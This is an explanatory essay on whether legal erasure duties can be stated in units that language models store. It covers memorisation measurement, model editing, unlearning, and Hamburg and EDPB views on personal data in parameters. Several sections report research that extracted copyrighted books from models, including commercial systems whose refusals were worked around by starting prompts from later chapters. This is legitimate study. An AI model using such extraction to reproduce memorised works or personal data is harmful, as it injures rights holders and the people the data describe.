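# Whether Legal Erasure Duties Can Be Stated in Units That AI Models Store

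## What does the law say must be erased, and what is a trained model?

An erasure duty is a legal obligation to remove information. Privacy statutes in the European Union, California and elsewhere require organisations to erase data about a person, usually when that person asks. Copyright law allows a court to order the destruction of unlawful copies of a song, an article or another work. Lawmakers wrote these rules for separate objects, such as a customer file or a printed book, that someone can find and destroy without affecting anything else. An AI model consists of numbers, often billions, that a computer adjusted while processing a huge collection of documents. Each number reflects many documents at once, so the model has no such separate parts. Anyone who wants something erased from a model therefore has to specify the *unit of erasure*, the thing that must be removed. Lawyers and engineers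 start from different lists of possible units.

### Two cases

Suppose a woman named Mara Lindqvist went bankrupt many years ago. A shop where she once bought furniture holds one customer record about her. Thirty web pages report the bankruptcy and give her name. Five more pages don't name her, but a reader can identify her by combining their details (the town, the trade and the year the business failed). All thirty-six items went into the training data of one language model, and Lindqvist now wants the customer record and the information about her bankruptcy erased.

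The other case concerns a song lyric. One website publishes it under a licence from the rights holder. Another 500 pages, such as fan sites, forum posts and reviews that quote the chorus, contain all or part of it. All 501 pages are in the same model's training data, and the rights holder wants the lyric removed.

### Personal data and the duty to erase them

Article 17 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) gives a person (the *data subject*) the right to have personal data about them erased without undue delay. The *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must erase them if any one of six grounds applies: (1) the controller no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for; (2) the data subject withdraws consent, and no other legal ground supports the processing; (3) the data subject objects to direct marketing, or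 objects to other processing that the controller has no overriding legitimate reason to continue; (4) the controller processed the data unlawfully; (5) another law requires their erasure; or (6) the controller collected the data when offering an online service to a child.

The right to erasure has five exceptions. A controller may keep data as far as it needs them for freedom of expression and information, for a legal obligation or public task, for public health, for legal claims, or for archiving, research or statistics that erasure would seriously impair. So the shop can probably keep Lindqvist's invoice for as long as tax law requires, and a newspaper that published one of the thirty pages has an obvious free-expression argument for keeping it. It is less clear whether the model's developer can use the same argument, since the developer processes the data for its own purposes.

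Article 17 of the EU regulation mentions cost only once. A controller that has made the data public must take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell other controllers that the person wants links and copies erased. The duty to erase the controller's own data has no such allowance. The regulation also does not define erasure. Article 4 defines twenty-six terms, but the word appears there only in the definition of processing, in the phrase "erasure or destruction", which suggests that the drafters had two different acts in mind.

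Article 4 does define the object of the duty. Personal data are "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", and a person is identifiable if someone can pick them out directly or indirectly, by a name, a number, a location or some trait of body, finances or social position. The definition depends on whom the information is about, not on its file, format or location. Jensen, in *Data Subject Rights and Machine Learning Models*, separates data from information by noting that the character "3" on its own relates to nobody, while a statement that the speaker has three children is information about the speaker. According to the European Commission's *Definitions of “personal data” and “processing”*, separate pieces of information also count as personal data if together they lead to a particular person. Finding personal data therefore takes more than a text search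 for a name. Lindqvist's five unnamed pages fit the Commission's description, although a search for "Lindqvist" would not find them.

The definition has so far stayed the same despite an attempt to change it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding a paragraph to Article 4(1), partly to settle the status of pseudonymised data, according to *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026) from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Pseudonymised data can't be attributed to a person without separately held information. In October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to keep the existing wording, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next.

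California's right is narrower and more explicit about what deletion involves. Under the statute, as reproduced in the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Sec. 5. Consumers’ Right to Delete Personal Information*, a consumer can ask a business to delete only what it has collected "from the consumer", and the business must then delete it from its records. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024) defines personal information about as broadly as the GDPR does, and lists AI systems that can output it among the formats in which it can exist. But its definition excludes publicly available information, which includes government records and whatever a business reasonably believes came lawfully from widely distributed media. If Lindqvist lived in California, the right would cover her record at the shop. It would probably not cover the thirty pages, both because the developer did not collect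 them from her and because bankruptcies are usually a matter of public record.

Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), a business can comply with a deletion request by permanently erasing the information, removing whatever links it to the person, or combining it into group figures. The business can delay erasing backup copies until someone restores or uses them. The second and third methods remove only the link to the person and leave other material in place, so California already accepts an erasure that destroys no particular object. A business may also refuse a request that would take "disproportionate effort", which means that the effort of responding significantly outweighs the foreseeable effect on the consumer of not responding. Technical limitations count in that comparison, but a business that never set up adequate procedures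 for requests cannot refuse on this ground.

### Works and copies

Copyright protects a work, such as a song, an article or a photograph, as its author's expression. It does not protect the facts in the work. Anyone may report without a licence that a song came out in 1998 and is about a divorce, but printing the chorus can require one. A single picture can contain both protected and unprotected elements. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) discusses a portrait photograph of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz. The photographer's copyright covers choices such as lighting and framing, but not the shape of her face or her hairstyle.

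*Reproduction* means making a copy of all or part of a work, and the US definition of a copy is broader than everyday usage. The Copyright Act defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed and "from which the work can be perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated", with the help of a machine if necessary. Cooper and Grimmelmann call this a functional definition. A film disc is a copy of the film because a player can show it, and so is a drive that holds the film at a lower resolution in another file format.

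Copyright law sets no fixed length at which part of a work becomes large enough to matter. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare two American decisions. One court held that "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug infringed the copyright in the film, while another held that the longer phrase "most personal sort of deodorant" was not protected by copyright. A copy may also be lawful because it is licensed, because it is fair use, or because the copyright has expired. The licensed website's copy of the lyric is lawful, though its licence does not necessarily cover a developer who copies from the site. The forum post that quotes one line may be lawful too.

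Privacy law and copyright law both apply to what a page contains rather than to the page itself, but privacy law covers information that relates to a person, while copyright law covers the expression in a work. If someone rewrites a news page about Lindqvist in fresh words, the newspaper may no longer have a copyright complaint, but Lindqvist still has a privacy complaint because the new page relates to her. Deleting the singer's name from a lyric page may remove the personal data, but it leaves the whole copyrighted work in place.

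### How training works

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called *parameters* or weights. It takes in a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In Cooper and Grimmelmann's example, a model trained on fairy tales would probably give "time" the highest probability after "once upon a". To produce a longer text, software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again.

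Training sets the parameters. A developer first gathers documents by scraping the web or taking in records from organisations such as the shop. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain in which the developer filters the material, may remove names and other identifiers, and may add labels or invented data. The model then receives a series of *training examples*. An example need not match a document or a work, since one long article may supply several examples.

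The computer then repeats a single operation a very large number of times. It runs the model on an example (in practice, on a small batch) and compares the predicted probabilities with the token that really comes next. From this it calculates the *loss*, a number that is high when the model gave the real token a low probability. For each parameter it works out which small change would lower the loss, and it makes all of these changes at once. In the plainest version of the method:

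new θ = old θ − η · g(old θ, example)

Here θ is the full list of parameters, η is a small step size, and g is the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter at the current values.

A page about Lindqvist thus changes the same parameters that every other page changes. The gradient at each step also depends on the value of θ after the earlier steps, so training on her page at step 1,000 slightly changes every later gradient. A developer who recorded the update from step 1,000 and subtracted it at the end would not get the model that training without the page would have produced.

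### Memorisation, regurgitation and extraction

Cooper and Grimmelmann define a model as having *memorised* a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. *Regurgitation* happens when the model outputs such a copy, whatever the user intended. *Extraction* is regurgitation that a user deliberately caused. Memorisation happens during training and is a property of the model, while regurgitation and extraction happen when someone uses it.

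Lotz's portrait is the standard illustration of memorisation. When researchers prompted the image generator Stable Diffusion with only her name, it produced a grainier version of one particular photograph from its training data. Cooper and Grimmelmann contrast this with pictures of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford, which another generator made on request. The character is recognisable, but no such picture existed for the model to copy, so this is not memorisation, though it may still be a copyright problem.

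The economist Tyler Cowen has objected that a clever enough prompt proves nothing about the model, because one could also "find" a *New York Times* article in a toothpick by measuring it in the right units. This objection holds for prompts that already contain the text, but Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that it fails for the *Times*'s own examples, in which ChatGPT continued an article with passages that the prompt had not supplied. They add that a given model cannot be prompted to produce just any text.

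A model may also never output text it has memorised. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to the Google Books database, which holds complete scans but withholds some pages from every searcher. A developer can likewise put filters around a model so that the lyric never reaches a user. This is called *suppression*, and it leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

These definitions fit the lyric better than they fit Lindqvist. If the model outputs a new sentence stating that she once went bankrupt, it hasn't regurgitated anything, because the sentence isn't copied from any page, but the sentence is still information relating to her. Cooper and Grimmelmann acknowledge that people also speak of models memorising isolated facts, and they set that sense aside for their purposes, but a privacy regulator must consider it.

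### A row and a parameter

The shop's database stores Lindqvist's data in one row. An employee finds the row by customer number, deletes it, and searches again to confirm it is gone. The other customers' rows are unchanged.

A trained model does not keep each person's data in a record that can be looked up by customer number. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Data Digesters Registration Act* (2024), a legislative analysis, contrasts a spreadsheet's columns with a neural network, where training spreads each piece of data across the connections. How evenly it does so is an empirical question. A developer can remove specific data by retraining from scratch without it, at great expense. Researchers also have cheaper *machine unlearning* methods, which alter the trained model directly, with mixed results. The committee's claim that nobody can make an AI forget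 specific data was therefore too strong. But any change to the parameters may also change what the model outputs about other people and other songs, and nobody can confirm the result by looking for an empty row.

Deleting documents from the training collection does not settle the matter either. Grasshoff and colleagues stress that a model is not equivalent to its training data. It may retain nothing recoverable from some examples, and it may output information that no example contained. The model might combine the five unnamed pages and supply Lindqvist's name, or it might attribute to her a second bankruptcy that never happened. Both outputs relate to her, but no single document contains either. Grasshoff and colleagues conclude that a controller must examine the model itself to find out what it has stored.

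### Candidate units

An erasure duty could be stated in any of eight units, some of which need defining. A *fact* is a single piece of information, however worded. A *concept* is a whole subject, such as a person or a song, with everything the model associates with it. A *capability* is a kind of task the model can perform.

| Unit | Lindqvist | The lyric |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Her row in the shop's database, and none of the web pages | The licensed site's entry for the song, and none of the other 500 pages |
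| Work | Each article about her, as its author's expression; the bankruptcy itself falls outside | The lyric in every copy, including substantial parts |
| Training example | The pieces of text made from the record and the 35 pages, if the developer can find them | The pieces made from 501 pages, many with unrelated text around a line or two |
| Fact | The bankruptcy, from any source and in any wording, including by deduction | Title, writer and year, which copyright leaves free; not the wording as such |
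| Concept | Everything the model associates with her, including harmless or useful information | The song as a subject, including its story and reputation |
| Capability | Identifying people from scattered clues, or answering questions about private individuals | Reciting song lyrics, including those in the public domain |
| Output | Any response that states or implies the bankruptcy; the parameters may stay the same | Any response that contains the lyric or a substantial part; the parameters may stay the same |
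| Whole model | All of the above, along with everything the model holds about anyone else | All of the above, along with every other work and every lawful use of the model |

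## How do models hold texts and facts about people?

Researchers infer what a model holds from its behaviour because, unlike a database, it has no rows to look up. They measure the probability the model assigns to a known text, or they change the training data or the parameters and see how the output changes.

### The probability of extracting a passage

The usual test takes 100 tokens of a known text, gives the model the first 50 as a prompt and checks whether it continues with the other 50. Fifty tokens are about 38 words, the length of a short chorus. In its simplest form the test has a yes-or-no result: software picks the most probable token at each step, and the continuation either matches or doesn't. But many systems pick tokens partly at random, so one prompt can produce the lyric on the first attempt and something else on the second. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting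 memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculate the probability of an exact match. If the passage z consists of the tokens z₁ to z₁₀₀, this is the product of fifty conditional probabilities:

p_z = P(z₅₁ | z₁ … z₅₀) × P(z₅₂ | z₁ … z₅₁) × … × P(z₁₀₀ | z₁ … z₉₉)

Running the model once over the passage yields all fifty numbers, so the tester does not have to generate any text. The result also shows how many attempts a user would need. If someone enters the same prompt n times, the chance of at least one exact match is 1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ. Setting that equal to a desired probability of success p and solving for n gives:

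n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − p_z)

Suppose a model gives each of the 50 tokens a probability of 0.9. The probability of producing the whole passage is then 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5% per attempt. An even chance of seeing the passage takes about 135 attempts, and a 95% chance takes about 580. A small increase in the token probabilities, from 0.9 to 0.99, raises the probability of the passage to about 60% per attempt. A 100-token continuation at 0.9 per token has a probability of about 0.0027%, and an even chance of seeing it takes about 26,000 attempts.

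A match is good evidence of memorisation only if the model could not easily have produced the text another way. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object that users can coax a language model into outputting almost any string. A model may also calculate an answer it never saw, such as the 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰. Cooper and Grimmelmann's answer to the toothpick argument applies to the objection about coaxing, since the prompt in this test contains none of the 50 tokens that the tester looks for. As a control, Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books, on one such book. It reproduced only famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible. They also tested Llama models on books that came out after the models' training had ended. In one of these books, leaving aside the copyright notice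 and popular quotations, every passage had a probability below 10⁻¹³ percent, compared with the 0.1% threshold for success in the main experiments.

Failing to extract a text from a model is much weaker evidence than succeeding. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The parameters were the same in both tests, so the shorter prompts missed most of what the model held.

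### What the book studies found

Cooper and colleagues applied this test to 200 books and 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 titles that circulated through file-sharing and that several developers used for training. The researchers drew 100 of the books at random and chose the other 100 deliberately, including popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors suing Meta. In each book, they tested 100-token passages starting about every ten characters, then calculated the share of the text that lay inside at least one extractable continuation.

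Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was an exception for some titles. At the 0.1% threshold, its extractable passages covered about 96.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and the researchers got it to generate a nearly exact copy of the entire novel from only the first few words. Coverage of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, did not exceed 0.4% in any model. The next table gives the covered share of both books at higher thresholds for three models whose training data included Books3.

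| Model | Book | Covered at 1% or more per attempt | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
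| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Averages hide this variation. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of a random sample of passages from Books3, but nearly all of *Harry Potter* and Orwell's *1984*. So neither a model's average nor proof that a book was in its training data is enough to establish whether the model holds that book. To find out whether a model holds the lyric, someone has to test that model for it.

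Exact matching also misses copies with small errors. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) counts both exact copies and continuations within five edits of the original. In one comparison, a smaller Llama 2 model could reproduce 208 passages only with such errors, and the 70-billion-parameter version could reproduce 106 of them exactly. Larger models assigned much higher probabilities to passages that the smaller ones had already memorised.

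Companies that sell access to a model usually add safeguards against reciting copyrighted text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025 to see how much text could still be extracted despite these safeguards. The tests used 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright in the United States, plus a control, a novel from July 2025 that the models could not have seen. The score, near-verbatim recall, is the share of a book that appears in the output, in the right order, in nearly exact stretches of at least 100 words. The best runs on *Harry Potter* scored 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. Most of the runs on copyrighted books scored 10% or less, and the control produced no extraction. The settings differed between systems, so the figures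 cannot be used to rank them. The figures are also old for this field, but the measurement problem they illustrate does not depend on the model.

GPT-4.1's low score of 4.0% still represents about 3,200 words of the novel, and the output ended there because the system refused to continue after the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues point out that a refusal does not mean the model has not memorised the rest, and runs that started from later chapters revealed more memorised text. If a rights holder asks for the lyric and the system declines, it may only be suppressing text that the model still holds. A test after unlearning can mislead in the same way. Ease of extraction may matter in itself in copyright disputes. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to treat a model as containing a copy only if extraction is straightforward.

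### How much a model can hold

Extraction can show that a model holds a passage, but it does not show how much the model holds altogether. Morris and colleagues measured the total in bits (one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). Their idea is that a model has memorised a text to the extent that having the model makes the text shorter to write down. If a model gives a text the probability q, an efficient code needs about −log₂ q bits for it. To avoid counting ordinary knowledge of English as memorisation, they compare the trained model with a reference model that represents general patterns:

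unintended memorisation = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with both models

For their main measurement, the researchers removed general patterns by training models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits of unpredictable information. If a trained model assigns such a string a probability of 1/16, the string can be encoded in 4 bits, and the model has memorised the other 700. The researchers trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on increasing numbers of strings. The total amount memorised rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the added precision was not used for storage.

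Other set-ups give different values. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li estimated about 2 bits per parameter from invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the random-data method with a different family of models and found about 0.8. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a lower bound of up to 2 bits per parameter for adapters, small sets of parameters that developers add to a finished model and train on new data. A few bits per parameter is therefore a reasonable order-of-magnitude estimate, but not a constant.

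Even by the highest estimate, a model cannot store the whole of a modern training set. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 3.6 gigabytes, or about one two-thousandth of the size of that text. The comparison is rough, because text compresses well and the estimate comes from much smaller models, but most documents cannot be stored word for word.

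In their experiments on real text, Morris and colleagues carefully removed duplicates. Once the training set was large enough, the models continued training passages correctly no more often than passages they had never seen, so the remaining successes were due to generalisation. The *Harry Potter* result is compatible with this, because a training set is likely to contain many copies and quotations of popular books. The same is true of the lyric, with its 501 pages.

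A document can also leave a trace too weak for extraction. In some of these experiments, a statistical test identified training passages with a score of 0.97 out of 1, even though the model could not complete any of them. The test worked for small training sets, but Morris and colleagues predict that for current models the same kind of test will do no better than guessing on an average passage.

### One text, many sources

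Deleting exact repeats from training data may not prevent memorisation, because altered copies of a passage can also strengthen a model's memory of it. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) measured this effect by altering artificial 100-token passages in various ways and adding the altered copies to the training data of four small models. It compared how much one altered copy strengthened a model's memory of the original with how much one exact copy did.

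A copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy in the two models at the ends of the range. With half of the tokens replaced, it counted for 0.13 to 0.19. A copy with one random token inserted between each block of 20 original tokens counted for 0.83. The same blocks scattered separately through the training data counted for 0.48, so the model was connecting the blocks across the inserted tokens. If a hundred fans post the chorus with a tenth of the words wrong, their posts may strengthen the model's memory of it about as much as sixty exact copies.

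Such variants are common. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a large training collection whose makers had already removed duplicate documents. A passage with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 variants with about a tenth of the tokens changed, and more than 20,000 with about half changed. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) compares memorised passages with passages that a model learned at a similar rate but did not memorise, and finds that the memorised ones usually overlap more with the rest of the training data. In one group of mathematical web pages, the median overlap was about 4,700 for the memorised passages and 35 for the others. For one model, the emails of the company Enron at first showed the opposite, but the usual pattern returned when the researchers counted longer shared runs of text.

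A stricter test is to delete the passages and train again, as Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) did in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. At each of four model sizes, they trained a model on 33.6 billion tokens and collected the 50-token passages whose second half it completed exactly (151,598 passages for the 1.6-billion-parameter model). They then deleted every exact occurrence of those passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new models still completed up to about 40% of the deleted passages.

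The researchers searched the training data for the source of a random sample of these surviving passages and found near-duplicates of every one. Fewer passages survived when the researchers deleted any stretch that shared as few as five consecutive tokens with a target. About 1% remained, and these were increasingly patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-deletion design on another model with 1,000 memorised passages. Many of the passages that model could recite were software licences and similar boilerplate, which developers copy repeatedly with small changes.

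In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues produced this effect deliberately. They further trained existing models on damaged versions of recent texts. No damaged version contained a long exact run of the original, yet some of the models then completed the originals word for word.

For the rights holder, removing the licensed page would probably achieve little, and even if all the exact copies were removed, the model might still memorize the lyric from the misquotations. The five-token filter would come closer to removing the lyric, but it would also delete unrelated text that shares five tokens with a line of it. Lindqvist's case is different because Shilov and colleagues found that this kind of memory depends mostly on wording. Replacing words with ones that fit the meaning preserved only slightly more of the memory than replacing them at random. A model trained on thirty differently worded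 articles about her bankruptcy may therefore contain no article that anyone can extract, but it may still answer a question about the bankruptcy correctly.

### How a fact can be a key and a value

Research on how models store facts has concentrated on the feed-forward parts of transformers, the design that most language models use. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which carries information from one token's position to another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. The feed-forward part is often called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron. In 2021 and 2022 Geva and colleagues observed that these parts often behave like a store of keys and values. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes the later editing experiments as strong evidence that MLPs are one place where facts are stored.

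*Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) puts the idea in one equation:

W k = v

The key k is a list of numbers that represents the subject, such as "Mara Lindqvist", at this layer. W is a table of parameters. Multiplying W by k gives the value v, another list of numbers, which makes the model more likely to output an attribute such as "bankrupt". To change the fact, an editor looks for a small adjustment Δ to W such that (W + Δ)k equals a new value.

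All keys share W, so it has no separate row for each person that someone could delete. The simplest edit changes W only along the direction of Lindqvist's key. If her key and another person's both have length 1 and overlap by 0.8, this edit changes her value by the intended amount and the other person's by 80% of that amount. Editing methods reduce such side effects by choosing Δ so that the values for a sample of other keys stay nearly the same, but the sample cannot include everyone the model holds something about.

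Meng and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind in 2022, along with a way of locating facts that they call causal tracing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate the tracing with the sentence "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. After the researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", the probability falls to 0.001. They then restore the original numbers at a few neighbouring layers at a time. Wherever this brings back "Seattle", the calculation there must carry information about the fact. On average the effect was strongest in fairly early feed-forward layers, so Meng and colleagues edited those layers, and the edits worked.

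Hase and colleagues tested whether successful edits confirm where a fact is stored, and found little evidence that they do. For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they compared the strength of the tracing signal at a layer with the success of an edit at the same layer. If facts are best edited where they are stored, edits should succeed more where the signal is stronger. At layer 6, the usual place for an edit, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Edits achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement at every tested layer except the last, even though tracing placed many of the facts at other layers.

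Hase and colleagues also tried other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact without replacing it with a false one. Tracing helped most with an artificial task designed to resemble tracing, but even there, always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing result. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that an engineer has found and removed the original fact. The edit may override the fact at another point in the calculation, and some of the original could remain.

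Later work makes it seem even less likely that a model stores each fact in a single place. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) finds that several layers must process a fact before the model can use it, and that no single layer retrieves it. Most of the examples in this research concern well-known subjects such as Paris or the Space Needle, so it is an open question whether a bankruptcy that appears on 35 pages leaves a comparable trace in the model.

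### Separating recitation from skill

Attempts to locate memorised text have had similar results. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that memorisation in the Pythia models extends across the network, with peaks in the lower layers and in the feed-forward parts. Attention also plays a role. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reduced word-for-word recitation by removing redundant attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of a layer. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) suggests that early layers prepare the recall of a text and later ones turn it into output probabilities. This is still a hypothesis, but it might explain why interfering at different depths can disrupt recitation.

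Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for directions instead of layers. A direction is a particular combination of changes to many parameters, and its curvature is how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move along it. Moving along a direction that serves a skill many texts need raises the loss on nearly all of them, so its average curvature is high. A direction that serves one memorised passage may matter greatly for that passage but looks almost flat when averaged over many texts. The researchers removed the flattest directions from three layers of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model.

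The edit cut the share of a set of memorised training passages that the model reproduced exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. For a separate set of historical quotations, the share fell to 16.1%. An older method, which needs a list of memorised passages to work from, reduced the share to 6.0% for the first set but left it at 60.0% for the quotations, so it was much less effective on text outside its list.

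The edit barely changed scores on logical reasoning, which stayed at 95% to 106% of their earlier level, or on answering questions from a supplied document (93% to 99%). Scores fell more on factual questions answered from memory (74% to 86%) and on arithmetic (66% to 74%). In one word problem, the edited model reasoned as before up to the final sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but then gave 220 instead of 260.

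The losses were largest for rare facts. Accuracy at naming a country's largest city hardly changed, while accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%. Lindqvist's bankruptcy is presumably closer to the second group, so an edit like this might well weaken the model's recall of it. But the edit would also weaken recall of many other rare facts, and Merullo and colleagues offer no way to select hers. Their method separates recitation from reasoning in bulk, without separating one song from another.

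### Which units have a counterpart in the parameters

The whole model is the only one of the eight candidate units that corresponds exactly to something stored. It is the set of parameter values, which a developer can copy or delete as a file.

Some models hold something that partly corresponds to a work. Extraction tests leave little doubt that Llama 3.1 70B holds *Harry Potter*, but nobody has found a group of parameters that holds only that book, and the tests found little or nothing of most other books. Models also hold something that partly corresponds to a fact. Model-editing methods can change the value that a model returns for a particular key, but the parameters they alter are also used for other facts, and the model may still reach the old answer by another route.

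The closest counterpart in the model to a concept such as "everything the model associates with Lindqvist" is the list of numbers it computes at the last token of the name. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* notes that researchers can estimate from this list how much information a model holds about the subject. The counterpart is partial at best, however, because the list exists only while the model is running and the parameters that produce it also process every other name. Broad capabilities also have partial counterparts, since arithmetic and logical reasoning depend to some extent on different directions. None of these experiments isolates a capability as narrow as reciting song lyrics.

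No one has yet found anything in a model's parameters that corresponds to a single record or training example. The shop's row and the licensed lyric page both changed the parameters during training, but so did all the other training data, and near-duplicates can have much the same effect even if the row and the page are left out. The model generates an output only when someone enters a prompt, and the parameters determine how probable that output is.

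## Does a trained model contain personal data?

The right to erasure covers only personal data. If a model's parameters contain none, Lindqvist can ask the developer to delete her pages from the training collection and her name from saved chats, but she has no claim on the model itself. If the parameters do contain personal data, the developer or anyone else who has the model file needs a legal ground even to keep it on a server, because Article 4 of the GDPR lists storage as an example of processing. European authorities have disagreed about whether parameters contain personal data.

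### The Hamburg authority's argument

In July 2024 the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection, a German state regulator, concluded in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that language models store no personal data. The discussion paper is not legally binding. Denmark's data protection authority had reached the same conclusion in October 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregate results.

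The Hamburg data protection authority's argument starts with tokens, the fragments into which software splits text before a model processes it. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". No fragment carries information about a person, and the full name appears nowhere in the model. After "Mü", the parameters only make "ller" more likely than, say, "he" (as in *Mühe*, German for "effort"), and the authority regards this as a pattern of the language. It contrasts the fragments with data that identify or describe a particular person, such as the IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers that the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has accepted as personal data.

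This argument is flawed because it examines the pieces separately. Lindqvist's row in the shop's database relates to her, even though no single letter in it relates to anyone. Similarly, a fact about her in a model would lie in the combined effect of many parameters, which make some words more probable after her name. GPT-J's association between the Space Needle and Seattle is knowledge about one building rather than a pattern of English.

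One of Hamburg's examples also counts against its position. The authority argues that nobody can safely adjust parameters for a single purpose, and cites an experiment in which Anthropic amplified a model's internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, after which the chatbot talked about little else. But the researchers could do this only because they had found a pattern of activity in the model that corresponded to one particular bridge.

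Hamburg also argues that a model generates each response afresh, and that no key can restore the full training data the way a key decrypts a file. Both points are correct, and the measurements of model capacity support the second. But neither shows that a model contains no personal data, since a controller that has lost most of its archive still has duties about the files that remain.

Finally, the Hamburg authority doubts that extraction attacks count as a means of identifying a person. Under the Court's case law, a person is identifiable only through means that the law allows and that don't take disproportionate time, cost or labour. Extraction attacks require expertise, may break German criminal law if the attacker defeats a safeguard, and require the training data to tell memorized text from invented text. One research team had reported spending only $200 on an attack, but the authority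 replies that this sum covers the queries and not the expertise, the working time or the comparison with nine terabytes of data.

Later evidence has weakened this argument. Researchers extracted *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B without having to defeat a safeguard, because anyone can download that model. A developer has the training data and may lawfully test its own model. An employer who types Lindqvist's name into a chatbot and believes the answer does not need to compare it with anything. Still, the best extraction results are for texts that appear online very many times. A given model may well hold nothing recoverable about someone with 35 pages, so Hamburg's position would hold for Lindqvist even though it is wrong as a general rule.

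### The EDPB's test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, took a different view in December 2024. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), requested by the Irish authority, finds that personal data from the training set may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters. The parameters may differ from the original data and still carry the same information. Encoding information does not take it outside the law, since information can relate to a person even when only a machine can read it.

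Some models cannot be anonymous. The EDPB's examples are a model fine-tuned to imitate one person's voice and a model designed to answer questions about specific people using its training data. A general chatbot that readily answers "Who is Mara Lindqvist?" comes close to the second example, and the EDPB's opinion gives little guidance on how to distinguish the two.

Every other model needs an individual assessment. It is anonymous only if both of the following are insignificantly likely for any data subject, taking into account all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use:

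1. Someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model.
2. Someone obtains such data through queries, intentionally or not.

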